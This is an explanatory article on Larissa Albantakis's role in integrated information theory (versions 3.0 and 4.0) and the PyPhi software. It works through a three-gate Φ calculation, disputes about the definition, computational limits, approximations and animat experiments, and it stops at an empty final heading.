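# Larissa Albantakis, IIT 3.0 and the PyPhi software for computing integrated information

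## Albantakis's part in the theory and the software

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in the early 2000s. Its central claim is that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts together have causal power over themselves that they lack separately. IIT measures this degree with a number, Φ (pronounced "phi"). A system with a Φ of zero has no experience. The definition refers only to causes and effects, not to any particular material or behaviour, so in principle it applies to brains, animals and computers.

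Larissa Albantakis, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, helped turn this idea into a procedure a computer can carry out. She is the second of three authors on the 2014 paper that set out version 3.0 of the theory, and the third of six on the 2018 paper about PyPhi, a free program that calculates Φ for small systems.

### Her research

Albantakis came to consciousness research from physics. She earned a diploma in physics in Munich in 2007 and a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Barcelona in 2011, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Principal Investigator* page. Her doctoral research used large simulated networks of neurons to study how people choose among several options and sometimes change their minds. She has been at Wisconsin since 2012, where she worked with Tononi before starting her own group in 2022.

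Much of her work there concerns causation in general. With Erik Hoel and Tononi, she asked whether describing a system in large units can capture more causal power than describing it in small ones. She and her co-authors later tried to make the question "what caused what?" precise enough to calculate. She has also studied "animats", small simulated agents whose networks evolve over many generations, and she and Tononi found adaptive advantages in networks with feedback and high integration. Animats suit a theory like IIT because the researcher knows every connection and can put the network into any state, which nobody can do with a brain. Her group's page, the 4C Computational Psychiatry Lab's *Code*, offers both PyPhi and a program for measuring the autonomy of such agents.

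She now holds a post in psychiatry. Her University of Wisconsin-Madison page, *Larissa Albantakis, PhD*, describes research on computational tools for tracing the causes of mental disorders in individual patients and in groups.

### From features of experience to physical requirements

Neuroscientists usually start from brain activity and ask when it goes together with reports of experience. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, went the other way. They doubted that correlations could ever explain, for instance, why the cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness although it has more neurons than the cortex and thalamus, or why consciousness fades early in sleep while the brain remains active. They began with features that they take to be undeniably true of every experience, which they call axioms. Take a person who sees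 a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right:

- Existence: the experience exists, and the person cannot doubt it.
- Composition: it has structure. It contains red, a triangle, the left side, and also a red triangle on the left.
- Information: it is this particular experience, and so differs from an immense number of others, such as seeing darkness or any frame of any film.
- Integration: it is one whole. Seeing a red triangle is not the same as seeing a colourless triangle plus a shapeless patch of red.
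- Exclusion: it has definite borders and a definite grain. Some things are in it and others are not, and it flows at one particular speed.

Each axiom has a corresponding postulate, an assumption about what a physical system must be like to have experiences with the feature the axiom describes.

A *unit* is one interacting part of a system, such as a neuron or a logic gate (a device that turns on or off according to a fixed rule about its inputs). The *state* of a system is the pattern of its units at one moment. For three units A, B and C, the state 100 means A is on while B and C are off. A system of n on/off units has 2ⁿ possible states, so three units have eight.

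The *transition probability matrix* (TPM) is a table that gives, for every state, the probability of each state at the next time step. Suppose that a system has just two units, and that at each step A copies what B was and B copies what A was. Its matrix is:

| State now (AB) | Next: 00 | Next: 10 | Next: 01 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
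| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If A made a copying mistake one time in ten, the row for 10 would instead give a probability of 0.9 to state 01 and 0.1 to state 11. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) explain in *PyPhi* that a researcher fills in the table by putting the system into every possible state and recording what follows. Just watching the system is not enough, because without copying errors it stays in state 00 if it starts there, and an observer would learn only one of the four rows.

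A *mechanism* is any set of one or more units in their current state, considered as a cause or an effect within the system. The two-unit system has three possible mechanisms (A, B, and the pair AB), and a three-unit system has seven.

The first two postulates are that mechanisms in a state exist and that they can combine into larger mechanisms. The information postulate is that a mechanism counts only if its current state narrows down both the possible past and the possible future of the system. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate this with an AND gate, which turns on only when all its inputs are on. If a three-input gate is on, only one of the eight possible input patterns can have come before. If it is off, seven remain possible, so an "off" carries much less information than an "on".

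The integration postulate is that cutting a mechanism into parts must lose some of this information. The size of the loss is φ ("small phi"), and a mechanism with φ above zero is a *concept*. A system's concepts together form its *cause-effect structure*, which the 2014 paper calls the conceptual structure. Φ ("big phi") is the corresponding measure for the whole system, and it measures how much the cause-effect structure changes under the cut that changes it least.

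Exclusion determines where one conscious system ends and another begins. Many overlapping sets of units in a brain or computer may have some Φ. A set is a *complex* only if its Φ is higher than that of every set overlapping it, and according to IIT only a complex is conscious.

### The identity claim and the gap before it

The theory's boldest claim, as Oizumi and colleagues present it, is that an experience *is* the cause-effect structure of a complex. The shape of the structure is what the experience is like, and Φ is how much experience there is. This is a much stronger claim than that brains with high Φ happen to be conscious. On the interpretation in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, consciousness is as basic a property of such systems as mass or charge is of certain particles.

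A digital camera's sensor, for example, has many photodiodes that respond to light without affecting one another, so the sensor as a whole has a Φ of zero, even though an observer can get a lot of information from the picture. A single photodiode, which the theory's proponents model as two interacting elements, has a tiny positive Φ and therefore, on the theory's account, a tiny amount of consciousness. Tononi accepts this conclusion, which critics regard as a reason to reject the theory.

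The axioms support all this less firmly than the word "axiom" suggests. Oizumi and colleagues call only the axioms self-evident and describe the postulates as unproven assumptions. In the encyclopedia entry, for example, IIT infers from the fact that experience exists that a conscious system must have causal power over itself. An epiphenomenalist, who believes that experiences have causes but no effects, can accept the axiom and deny that experience has any such power without contradiction. Tononi answers that the step is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. That is a respectable kind of argument, but it makes the postulates only as good as the explanation they give, and a rival theorist could accept all five axioms and propose a different physical account.

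Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, make the same point about the information postulate. They argue that even if each experience is specific, it does not obviously follow that a mechanism must have selective causes and effects within its own system. They also doubt that introspection can guarantee the axioms. Because these objections do not affect the arithmetic, one can calculate Φ correctly and still reject the claim that it measures consciousness.

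### What version 3.0 changed

IIT 1.0, which Tononi developed between 2001 and 2004, dealt only with stationary systems. IIT 2.0, developed largely by David Balduzzi and Tononi in 2008 and 2009, made integrated information depend on a system's state and introduced a geometrical description of the quality of an experience. IIT 3.0 followed in 2014, though a 2012 paper by Tononi already contained many of its ideas.

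The older versions relied on thought experiments about photodiodes and cameras for much of what the theory now bases on explicit axioms and postulates. Moon and Pae count the new axioms and postulates among the main changes, and most of the other changes are mathematical.

Version 2.0 measured only how much the current state revealed about the previous one. Version 3.0 measures both causes and effects and takes the smaller of the two values. A unit that receives signals from the rest of the system but never sends any back now contributes nothing, however much an outside observer could learn from it. Version 3.0 also allows a mechanism to constrain the past or future of any set of units in the system, whereas the older calculation used only the system's own previous states.

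Version 3.0 also changed how the theory compares probability distributions. Version 2.0 used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory that ignores how much two states differ. Version 3.0 uses the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest total of probability moved multiplied by distance moved that turns one distribution into another. Moving all the probability from state 000 to 001 gives a distance of 1, since one unit differs, and moving it from 000 to 111 gives 3. As a result, Φ is no longer measured in bits.

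Version 2.0 also had a single kind of integrated information, while version 3.0 distinguishes φ for mechanisms from Φ for whole systems. Complexes also can't overlap in 3.0, whereas under the earlier versions two overlapping sets of neurons in the same brain could both have been complexes.

Moon and Pae think these refinements have a major drawback, because almost every step now has to be done for both past and future, and for both mechanisms and systems. The calculation was already hard, and version 3.0 made it considerably harder. In practice, it is feasible only for systems of up to about a dozen units.

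### The papers and the programs

Albantakis is the second of three authors on the 2014 paper, after Masafumi Oizumi and before Tononi. Her publication list at the University of Wisconsin-Madison puts an asterisk beside both her name and Oizumi's, which usually means that two authors contributed equally. The same page describes her work with Tononi as "essential" for developing the theory's mathematical formalism. A university is not a neutral judge of its own staff, but the rest of the record fits this description. Equal contribution doesn't establish who devised which definition, so it would be a mistake to credit any single part of version 3.0 to her alone.

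On the software the record is more specific. The public repository of PyPhi includes a note that an earlier program in MATLAB, a commercial language for numerical computing, inspired the project. It lists seven people as the writers of that program: Albantakis, Oizumi, A. Hashmi, A. Nere, U. Olcese, P. Rana and B. Shababo. It directs questions about the MATLAB code and the 2014 paper to Albantakis, and questions about PyPhi to William Mayner. (The repository's citation of the 2014 paper also puts Albantakis first, which is not the published order.)

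Mayner is the first author of the 2018 PyPhi paper, followed by William Marshall, Albantakis, Graham Findlay, Robert Marchman and Tononi. Albantakis's clearest individual contribution was to PyPhi's predecessor and to the theory that both programs implement.

PyPhi takes a transition probability matrix and a current state, and returns the complex with the highest Φ together with its cause-effect structure. Mayner and colleagues intended it as a reference implementation that others can use to check their understanding of the rules. They tested it by reproducing the 2014 paper's results for a system of three logic gates. They also point to uses that do not depend on IIT being right about consciousness, since researchers have applied the framework to complexity, emergence and questions in biology.

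Writing a theory as a program means settling details that prose can leave vague, and some of these remain adjustable. For example, two possible causes of a mechanism can have the same φ. Oizumi and colleagues gave a rule for this case in a supplementary figure, which is to choose the cause that involves more units, although Moon and Pae complain that the exclusion postulate provides no answer to ties. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) instead set PyPhi to choose the cause with fewer units for some of their measures, and for the same measures went back to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A computed value of Φ therefore depends on the settings as well as on the system.

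Albantakis has continued to work on both the program and the theory. She is the last of five authors on *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (Gomez, Mayner and colleagues, 2020), which extended PyPhi to units with more than two states. She is also the first of sixteen authors on *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which introduced that version of the theory. The first eight names on that paper carry the same mark and are in alphabetical order, so her surname is enough to explain why she is listed first.

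Version 4.0 keeps the identity claim but rearranges the axioms that precede it. Existence becomes a "zeroth" axiom, the starting point for the others, and a new axiom, intrinsicality (an experience exists for the one who has it), replaces it among the five. The formulas also change, including the definition of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues still describe the theory as a work in progress. PyPhi has been updated to match these revisions, and *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, a study of sleep without rapid eye movements, used it to calculate Φ under the rules of 4.0. Two PyPhi results may therefore rest on different definitions, and a value of Φ from 2018 is not comparable with one from a 4.0 study.

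## How integrated information is calculated, worked through on three logic gates

Oizumi and colleagues explained version 3.0 with a system of three logic gates, and the PyPhi paper repeats the calculation for the same system. Each gate receives input only from the other two. A is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one of its inputs was on. B is an AND gate, which turns on only if both inputs were on. C is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one input was on. A is currently on and B and C are off, so the state is written as 100.

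The gates make no errors, so each state has one certain successor. The transition probability matrix therefore needs only a 1 (certainly on) or a 0 (certainly off) for each unit at the next step:

| State now (ABC) | A next (OR) | B next (AND) | C next (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
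| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

State 100 therefore leads to 001, and only 110 or 001 can have come before it.

PyPhi takes this table as 24 numbers, which give the probability that each of the three units will be on next, given each of the eight states. The user passes them to `pyphi.Network`, then chooses the units and the current state with `pyphi.Subsystem`. A second, optional table lists which units are connected. It speeds up the calculation, but a mistake in it can make the results wrong.

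### From the table to repertoires

A mechanism's *purview* is the set of units whose past or future state it constrains. Its *repertoire* is the probability distribution over the purview's states, given the mechanism's current state. A mechanism has one repertoire for causes and another for effects.

The calculation uses three operations. *Fixing* a unit means holding it in one state. *Noising* a unit means setting it on or off at random, with equal chances. *Cutting* a connection means sending the receiving unit a random signal along that connection, while the sender's other connections keep working.

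To calculate an effect repertoire, PyPhi fixes the mechanism's current state, randomizes every other unit and computes the probability of each possible next state of the purview. To find A's effect on B, for example, it fixes A on and randomizes C, and the AND gate B then turns on half the time. If A were random too, B would turn on only a quarter of the time, so A being on makes B more likely to turn on.

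To calculate a cause repertoire, PyPhi noises the units' past states, finds how often each past state of the purview leads to the mechanism's current state, and applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each past state. Since A is on, B or C must have been on before. That rules out 000 and 100 and leaves each of the other six states with a probability of 1/6. The methods `cause_repertoire()` and `effect_repertoire()` return the cause and effect repertoires as probability distributions. When a noised unit feeds two others, each receives its own random signal, because a shared signal would create a correlation unrelated to the mechanism.

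### From repertoires to φ

The next step is to find how much of a repertoire depends on the mechanism working as a whole. PyPhi divides the mechanism and its purview into parts, cuts the connections between the parts and recalculates the repertoire. It then computes the earth mover's distance between the original and recalculated repertoires. PyPhi tries every allowed division, and the one that gives the smallest distance is the *minimum-information partition*. That distance is φ for the mechanism and purview.

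Take the effect of the whole mechanism ABC on all three units. Uncut, the next state is 001 with certainty. The least damaging partition cuts B off from the mechanism and leaves the inputs to A and C alone. B is now an AND gate with two random inputs, so it turns on a quarter of the time. The partitioned repertoire gives 3/4 to state 001 and 1/4 to state 011. To turn one distribution into the other, 1/4 of the probability has to move between two states that differ in one unit:

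φ = 1/4 × 1 = 1/4

The method `effect_mip()` returns this value.

Now take the cause side of mechanism BC, with purview AB. Both B and C are off. An XOR gate is off only if its inputs matched, so the past state of AB was 00 or 11. B's being off makes 00 more likely: if A was off, the AND gate B had to be off, whereas if A was on, B would have been off only half the time. The probabilities are therefore 2/3 for 00 and 1/3 for 11. The least damaging partition removes B's contribution, which leaves 1/2 and 1/2. This time 1/6 of the probability moves, but it moves between states that differ in two units:

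φ = 1/6 × 2 = 1/3

The method `cause_mip()` does this calculation.

PyPhi repeats the process for every possible purview and keeps the one with the highest φ, using `mic()` for causes and `mie()` for effects. The largest purview doesn't always have the highest φ. For example, ABC's effect on all three units has a φ of 1/4, but its effect on A and C alone has a φ of 1/2. Including B lowers the value because cutting B's connections makes little difference.

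A mechanism's overall φ is the smaller of its best cause value and its best effect value. For A these are 1/6 and 1/4, so A is a concept with a φ of 1/6, which `concept()` reports.

### From concepts to Φ

`pyphi.compute.ces()` runs this search for all seven mechanisms and finds six concepts: A, B, C, AB, BC and ABC. AC is not a concept. Because C is off, the AND gate B will be off next whatever A does, so A adds nothing to C's effect on B. A and C affect the remaining units separately. Every possible effect of the pair can therefore be partitioned without loss, so its φ is zero.

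To get Φ, `pyphi.compute.sia()` divides the whole system into two parts, cuts the connections in one direction between them, and recalculates the concepts. With three units there are six such cuts. The one that changes the concepts least removes the connections from A and B to C.

The concepts A and B are unchanged because neither depends on signals into C. The other four disappear because C loses its causes, AB loses its effect on C, and BC and ABC both depended on C having causes.

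Each lost concept adds to Φ its own φ multiplied by the distance between its repertoires and the distributions that would hold with no mechanism at all. For C, the cause repertoire gives 1/2 each to 00 and 11 over AB. Spreading that evenly over all four states moves half the probability by one unit, a distance of 1/2. On the effect side, C's being off lowers A's chance of being on from 3/4 to 1/2 and B's from 1/4 to zero, which is another 1/2. The same arithmetic for all four gives:

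| Lost concept | φ | Cause distance | Effect distance | Contribution to Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| BC | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/12 |
| ABC | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1 |

The total is 23/12, or about 1.92. More than half of it comes from the single concept that involves all three units. (PyPhi prints 1.916665 rather than 1.916667, presumably because it approximates some of the distances numerically.)

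### Finding the complex

ABC, with a Φ of 1.92, is a complex only if no smaller set within it has a higher Φ. `pyphi.compute.major_complex()` checks this by comparing the candidate sets, holding the units outside each set in their current state.

With C held off, B stays off whatever A does, so the pair AB has a Φ of zero. With B held off, A and C copy each other, so AC is the same kind of two-unit copying system as the photodiode. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, list its Φ as 1. With A held on, B copies C and C does the opposite of B, and the pair BC also has a Φ of 1. Version 3.0 excludes single units because they can't be partitioned.

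The whole system, ABC, has the highest Φ, so it is the complex. In the 2014 paper, these gates belong to a network of six units, but any set that includes one of the other three has a Φ of zero, because those units do not have both causes and effects within the rest of the set.

### What the method assumes

The units must have discrete states and change in discrete time steps. The system must also have the Markov property, meaning its next state depends only on its present state.

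The method also requires conditional independence, meaning that, given the present state of the system, each unit's next state must be independent of the others'. If one hidden coin toss set two units at once, they would always match without either influencing the other, and the method has no way to represent this. PyPhi rejects a full state-to-state table that violates the requirement. The shorter format used above lists each unit's probability separately, which assumes independence, so PyPhi can't detect a violation there.

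The PyPhi paper warns that tables estimated from recordings such as EEG may not meet these conditions. The paper also assumes that the user has already chosen the right scale. The theory requires searching all scales, from molecules to brain regions and from microseconds to minutes, for the one with the highest Φ.

The least intuitive assumption is that all past states were equally likely. In the example, no state leads to 010 or 011, so the system can never enter either by itself. They still count as possible causes of A's being on, with a probability of 1/6 each, because IIT is meant to measure what a mechanism can do, regardless of what the system usually does. This is consistent with the theory's idea of causal power, but it makes Φ depend partly on states the system would reach only if someone put it there.

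### Disputes about the definition

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that for Φ to be plausibly identical to the amount of consciousness, no other formula should fit the axioms equally well and Φ should always be well-defined.

The choice of distance is an obvious difficulty because it can reverse the order of two results. The earth mover's distance gave 1/4 for ABC's effect and 1/3 for BC's cause above. With the same two cuts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in version 2.0 gives about 0.42 bits for ABC's effect and 0.08 for BC's cause. Oizumi and colleagues preferred the earth mover's distance because it should matter to a system whether one unit differs or two, but Hanson and Walker find it hard to see how facts about what an experience is like could decide between two such measures.

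Ties are a more serious problem, because they can leave Φ without a single value even when the formula is fixed. The worked example contains several. In one, C's effect has a φ of 1/4 whether it is measured on A, on B, or on both together. These three choices have different repertoires, and Φ depends on the repertoires. The table above uses A and B together. With A alone, C's effect distance falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the same cut gives 1.85 instead of 1.92.

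*Computing Integrated Information* (2016) had already checked a general formulation of the theory against the same three gates and found that tied repertoires leave Φ underdetermined. Hanson and Walker then wrote an extension of PyPhi that follows every tied option instead of picking one, and applied it to ten small systems from the literature. Only the photodiode had a unique Φ. A system made of one AND gate and one OR gate had 83 possible values, and a three-unit part of a model of the yeast cell cycle had 244, ranging from 0 to 0.83, where the published value was 0.09. For three of the ten systems, the possible values included both zero and positive numbers, so the theory did not determine whether they were conscious.

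These counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. The extension compares every version of the uncut system with every version of the cut one, so a concept that the cut leaves untouched can appear to change if the two versions resolve a tie differently. Resolving ties consistently would allow fewer values. Hanson and Walker's argument that ties get worse in larger systems is also weak, because they assume that the number of purviews grows as n!, but a system of n units has only 2ⁿ − 1. Neither point removes the basic difficulty, because a single tied effect is enough to create it.

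The 2014 rule of choosing the larger purview gives one value for each of the ten systems. Hanson and Walker put this down to the many two-input gates among them, and show that the rule fails for three majority gates with three inputs each, where tied purviews can be the same size. PyPhi then simply takes the first one it finds. The alternatives have their own costs:

- Choosing the smallest purview, as *Computing Integrated Information* proposed, also fails when the sizes match.
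- Redefining Φ using only sums of φ, another proposal from that paper, always gives one number. But it ignores the shapes of the repertoires, which are supposed to explain what an experience is like.
- Moon, in work separate from the paper with Pae, proposed discarding all tied purviews. The AND and OR pair then has a Φ of zero, although its gates clearly combine information from different inputs.

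Albantakis and colleagues have since offered a more general answer, the "principle of maximal existence", which holds that what exists is whatever exists the most. If two possible cause states tie on one measure, the system specifies the one with the higher integrated information. If overlapping candidate systems tie for the highest value, all of them are excluded and the next-best unique system becomes the complex.

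The new principle covers more cases than the rule about purview size, but it looks very much like the extra postulate that Hanson and Walker had argued any repair would need. Albantakis and colleagues defend it as a good explanation and do not derive it from the axioms. The rule for tied systems is also odd, since two equally strong candidates can both be ruled out as conscious in favor of a weaker one just because neither beats the other.

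### What version 4.0 changed

Version 3.0 compares whole probability distributions. Version 4.0 instead picks out one specific cause state and one specific effect state. It scores an effect state by its *intrinsic information*:

p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of that next state given the current state, and q is its average probability over all possible current states. In the three-gate example, state 100 leads to 001 with certainty, so p is 1. Only one of the eight states leads to 001, so q is 1/8. The result is log₂ 8 = 3.

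The calculation is slightly different on the cause side. Either 110 or 001 would certainly have produced the present state, which follows from a quarter of all states, so the logarithm is log₂ 4 = 2. But each is only 50% likely to have been the actual previous state, and multiplying by 1/2 gives 1. The two possible causes tie, so the new version still needs its tie-breaking rule even in this example. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. For example, *System Integrated Information* (2022) includes a system where two tied states lead to the same final value.

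The formula comes from a measure called the intrinsic difference. Albantakis and colleagues say it is the only measure with three properties that they match to the postulates. It is zero exactly when a system makes no difference, it rises when reliable units join the system and falls when purely noisy ones do, and it concerns one specific state rather than an average over states. This answers the dispute about distances better than version 3.0 did, though a critic can still question whether the axioms require those three properties.

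Version 4.0 also changes the order of the steps. Version 3.0 computes a full cause-effect structure for every candidate set, and again after every cut. Version 4.0 first finds the complex, using a simpler quantity, φₛ ("system phi"), which measures how much the best partition reduces how strongly the system specifies its chosen cause and effect states. Partitions can now have more than two parts, and the search for the best one adjusts for the number of connections each partition cuts. Single units can also be candidates. In one three-unit example from the paper, the complex is a pair with a φₛ of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for all three units and 0.04 for one unit alone.

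After the winning set is identified, the calculation works out its structure. Concepts are now called *distinctions*, and a distinction counts only if its cause and effect match the states chosen for the whole system. The structure also contains *relations*, which link distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states. Φ is now the sum of the φ values of all distinctions and relations, whereas in version 3.0 it measured the damage done by a cut. Φ still represents the quantity of consciousness, but φₛ now determines which set of units is conscious.

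### Which program computes which version

In mid-November 2026, PyPhi's standard installation command still installed release 1.2.0 from the Python Package Index. That release implements IIT 3.0. The code for IIT 4.0 is in the development version, which users install from the project's GitHub repository. The project describes this version as unfinished and possibly buggy.

Someone who follows PyPhi's standard instructions can easily miss that they are running an older version of the theory, because the online documentation already describes the newer code. The documentation's home page lists 4.0 as the latest form of the theory, and the configuration guide gives 4.0 as the default setting, with a version of the intrinsic difference in place of the earth mover's distance.

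The newer code can also do the version 3.0 calculation, using a configuration file that PyPhi's developers supply. A user needs either release 1.2.0 or the newer code with that file to reproduce the value of 1.92.

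## Why the calculation stops at about a dozen units, and what is used instead

The three-gate example involved seven mechanisms, seven possible purviews for each and six system cuts. These numbers grow exponentially with the size of the system. A system of n on/off units has:

- 2ⁿ states, each with its own row in the transition probability matrix
- 2ⁿ − 1 candidate sets that might be the complex (version 3.0 skips the single units)
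- 2ⁿ − 1 mechanisms in the largest candidate set
- 2ⁿ − 1 possible purviews for each mechanism's cause, and as many for its effect
- up to 2²ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide a mechanism and its purview in two
- 2ⁿ − 2 one-way cuts of the whole system, each followed by a new search for concepts

The searches are nested, so the number of comparisons multiplies. Without shortcuts, finding Φ for the three gates as a whole takes about 4,000 comparisons between repertoires. For ten units as a whole it takes about 3.6 trillion, and the whole is only one of 1,013 candidate sets. Each comparison also takes longer, because a repertoire doubles in length with every unit added to the purview.

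The PyPhi paper gives an upper bound on the running time for n units, proportional to n × 53ⁿ, and puts the practical limit at roughly 10 to 12 units. It also reports how long the search for the complex took on 32 processor cores for rings of majority gates, which tend to turn on when most of their inputs are on. The last column shows the times with "cut one", an approximation explained below.

| Units | Full calculation | With "cut one" |
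|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second | about 1 second |
| 5 | about 16 seconds | about 12 seconds |
| 7 | about 2.75 hours | about 0.63 hours |

The measured time rose about 620-fold from five to seven units, while the bound rises about 3,900-fold. The bound covers the worst case, and a ring lacks many connections, which lets PyPhi skip work.

The bound rises about 213,000-fold from seven to ten units. If the running time for rings kept growing at the measured rate instead, ten units would take about 15,000 times as long as seven, or nearly five years on the same machine. Two timings are weak evidence for this projection, but it suggests that only networks with a convenient structure can reach the limit of 10 to 12 units.

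Memory is a separate obstacle. Even in its shorter form, the transition probability matrix has n × 2ⁿ entries, which is 24 for three units, 10,240 for ten, and about 6 × 10⁹² for 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In principle, a sparse network doesn't need the full matrix. If each of 300 units has five inputs, 300 tables with 32 entries each describe the system completely. PyPhi uses such tables internally, but it extracts them from the full matrix.

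### Could a faster algorithm exist?

The bound applies only to PyPhi's algorithm. There appears to be no published proof that every method of calculating Φ in IIT 3.0 must be slow.

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Aaronson presumed that calculating Φ exactly, under an earlier definition, is "#P-hard" (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem), because calculating entropy exactly is already that hard. Aaronson also conjectured that even approximating Φ is NP-hard (at least as hard as finding out whether such a problem has any solution), including when each unit depends on only a few others. This remains a conjecture, and even if it were proved, fast methods could still exist for particular kinds of network.

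Some networks are regular enough that a proof can replace the search through partitions. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) analyzes networks made of cycles under IIT 4.0. A computer checked the partitions for networks of two to eight units, and a proof covers all larger sizes.

### Shortcuts and approximations

Three of PyPhi's shortcuts save time without changing the result.

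One shortcut uses the table of connections. PyPhi skips any candidate set that is not strongly connected, because its Φ must be zero. It also skips a purview if the mechanism and purview split into two blocks with no connections between them, since separating the blocks would lose nothing.

The second is caching. The cause repertoires of AB and AC over the same purview both depend on the repertoire of A, so PyPhi calculates it once and stores it. It can also save finished analyses to disk. Users have to clear these files when they upgrade, or PyPhi may return results from an older version of the algorithm.

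The third is a faster formula for the earth mover's distance. For a purview of ten units, the general method needs on the order of ten billion steps. For effects, the units' next states are independent of one another, so PyPhi can instead add up the change in each unit's own probability. In the three-gate example, cutting B off from ABC raised B's chance of being on from 0 to 1/4 and left A and C unchanged, so the distance is 1/4.

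This formula doesn't work for causes. Gate C was off, so A and B must have matched, with 00 and 11 equally likely. Considered alone, each unit had a 1/2 chance of having been on, the same as at random, so the formula would give a distance of zero when the true distance is 1/2.

PyPhi also offers two approximations, which are off by default. "Cut one" tries only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. For ten units, it tries 20 cuts instead of 1,022. Since Φ is the minimum over all cuts, searching fewer of them gives a value that is either exact or too high. With three units, every cut separates one unit from the other two, so the approximation changes nothing. With seven units, it made the calculation about four times faster.

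The "no new concepts" approximation saves work by rechecking only the existing concepts after each cut. Cutting a system occasionally creates a concept that the intact system lacked, and the approximation misses it, so the result can be too high or too low.

In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019), Nilsen, Juel and Marshall compared both approximations with exact values. They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six units and analyzed 61,224 states. Each unit turned on if its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. Both approximations had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact Φ, and "cut one" was typically about 2% too high. Assuming that the whole network was the complex gave a correlation of 0.94.

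However, the networks were very small. "Cut one" tests 12 of the 62 possible cuts with six units, but would test only 24 of 4,094 with twelve, so it might be less accurate on larger networks. Nilsen and colleagues also found that the approximations make the calculation feasible for only slightly larger systems, because the remaining steps still grow exponentially.

### An experiment small enough for exact values

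The calculation is feasible for small systems such as the simulated agents, or animats, that Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues studied in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014). Each animat had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units. It had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others as they drifted left or right. Because of a gap between the sensors, only blocks at least three units wide could activate both at once.

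Each run started with 100 animats that had no connections. The animats that handled more of their 128 blocks correctly left more offspring, whose wiring and logic mutated. After 60,000 generations, the researchers traced one animat's ancestors back to the start and analyzed the network every 512 generations. With 50 runs for each of four tasks, there were about 23,600 networks to analyze, most of them in several states.

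This was feasible because the sensors received nothing from the other units and the motors sent nothing back. Neither could belong to a complex, so no complex had more than four units.

| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average final success | Average correlation of Φ with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

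In Task 1, an animat could tell the two sizes apart from a single sensor reading. Task 4 required it to combine at least three successive readings, and Φ rose most in that task. All eight runs that passed 90% in Task 4 produced networks with a Φ above zero, and the best animat's Φ averaged 1.13.

Success did not generally require high Φ. Of the 13 runs that ended with a perfect score in Task 1, seven had a Φ of zero. Albantakis and colleagues also could not rule out a perfect solution to Task 4 with a Φ of zero.

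In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) attribute the advantage of integrated networks to their fitting more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. The limit of four hidden units therefore matters, because animats with more units might have needed less feedback. The experiment supports a claim about evolution under tight constraints but provides little evidence about large networks.

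### Upper bounds without a search

Even when a value can't be calculated, it can sometimes be bounded. In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) derived upper bounds for the quantities in IIT 4.0.

Their argument starts with a single connection. If random noise replaces one on/off input, the input still has its true value half the time, so the probability of any particular next state can't fall by more than half. That is a loss of at most one bit. So the φ of a mechanism cannot exceed the number of possible connections between its units and those of its purview. By similar reasoning, φₛ, which determines the complex in version 4.0, cannot exceed n(n − 1), or 89,700 for 300 units.

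Φ itself can be far larger because it adds up all the distinctions and relations. The φ values of the distinctions can total at most n²/2 × 2ⁿ, which is 36 for three units and 51,200 for ten. The number of possible relations grows much faster, from 127 for three units to about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten. (A formula from the version 4.0 paper adds up their φ values without listing them.)

In a system with more than one unit, the distinctions cannot all reach their individual φ limits, because raising the φ of one mechanism can lower the φ of others that overlap with it. For example, if every unit perfectly determines its own next state, larger mechanisms add nothing and their φ is zero. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also found that regular, grid-like networks are better suited to reaching high totals than randomly connected ones. For one highly regular family of networks, they cut the number of partitions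 to check for a mechanism of K units to K/2 + 1.

These results show how large Φ could be, but a system's actual Φ may be far below the upper bound. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that a densely connected region at the back of the cortex has an enormous Φ, while the cerebellum breaks up into small complexes with very little Φ. The bounds are compatible with this conjecture but don't establish it.

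### Substitute measures for recordings

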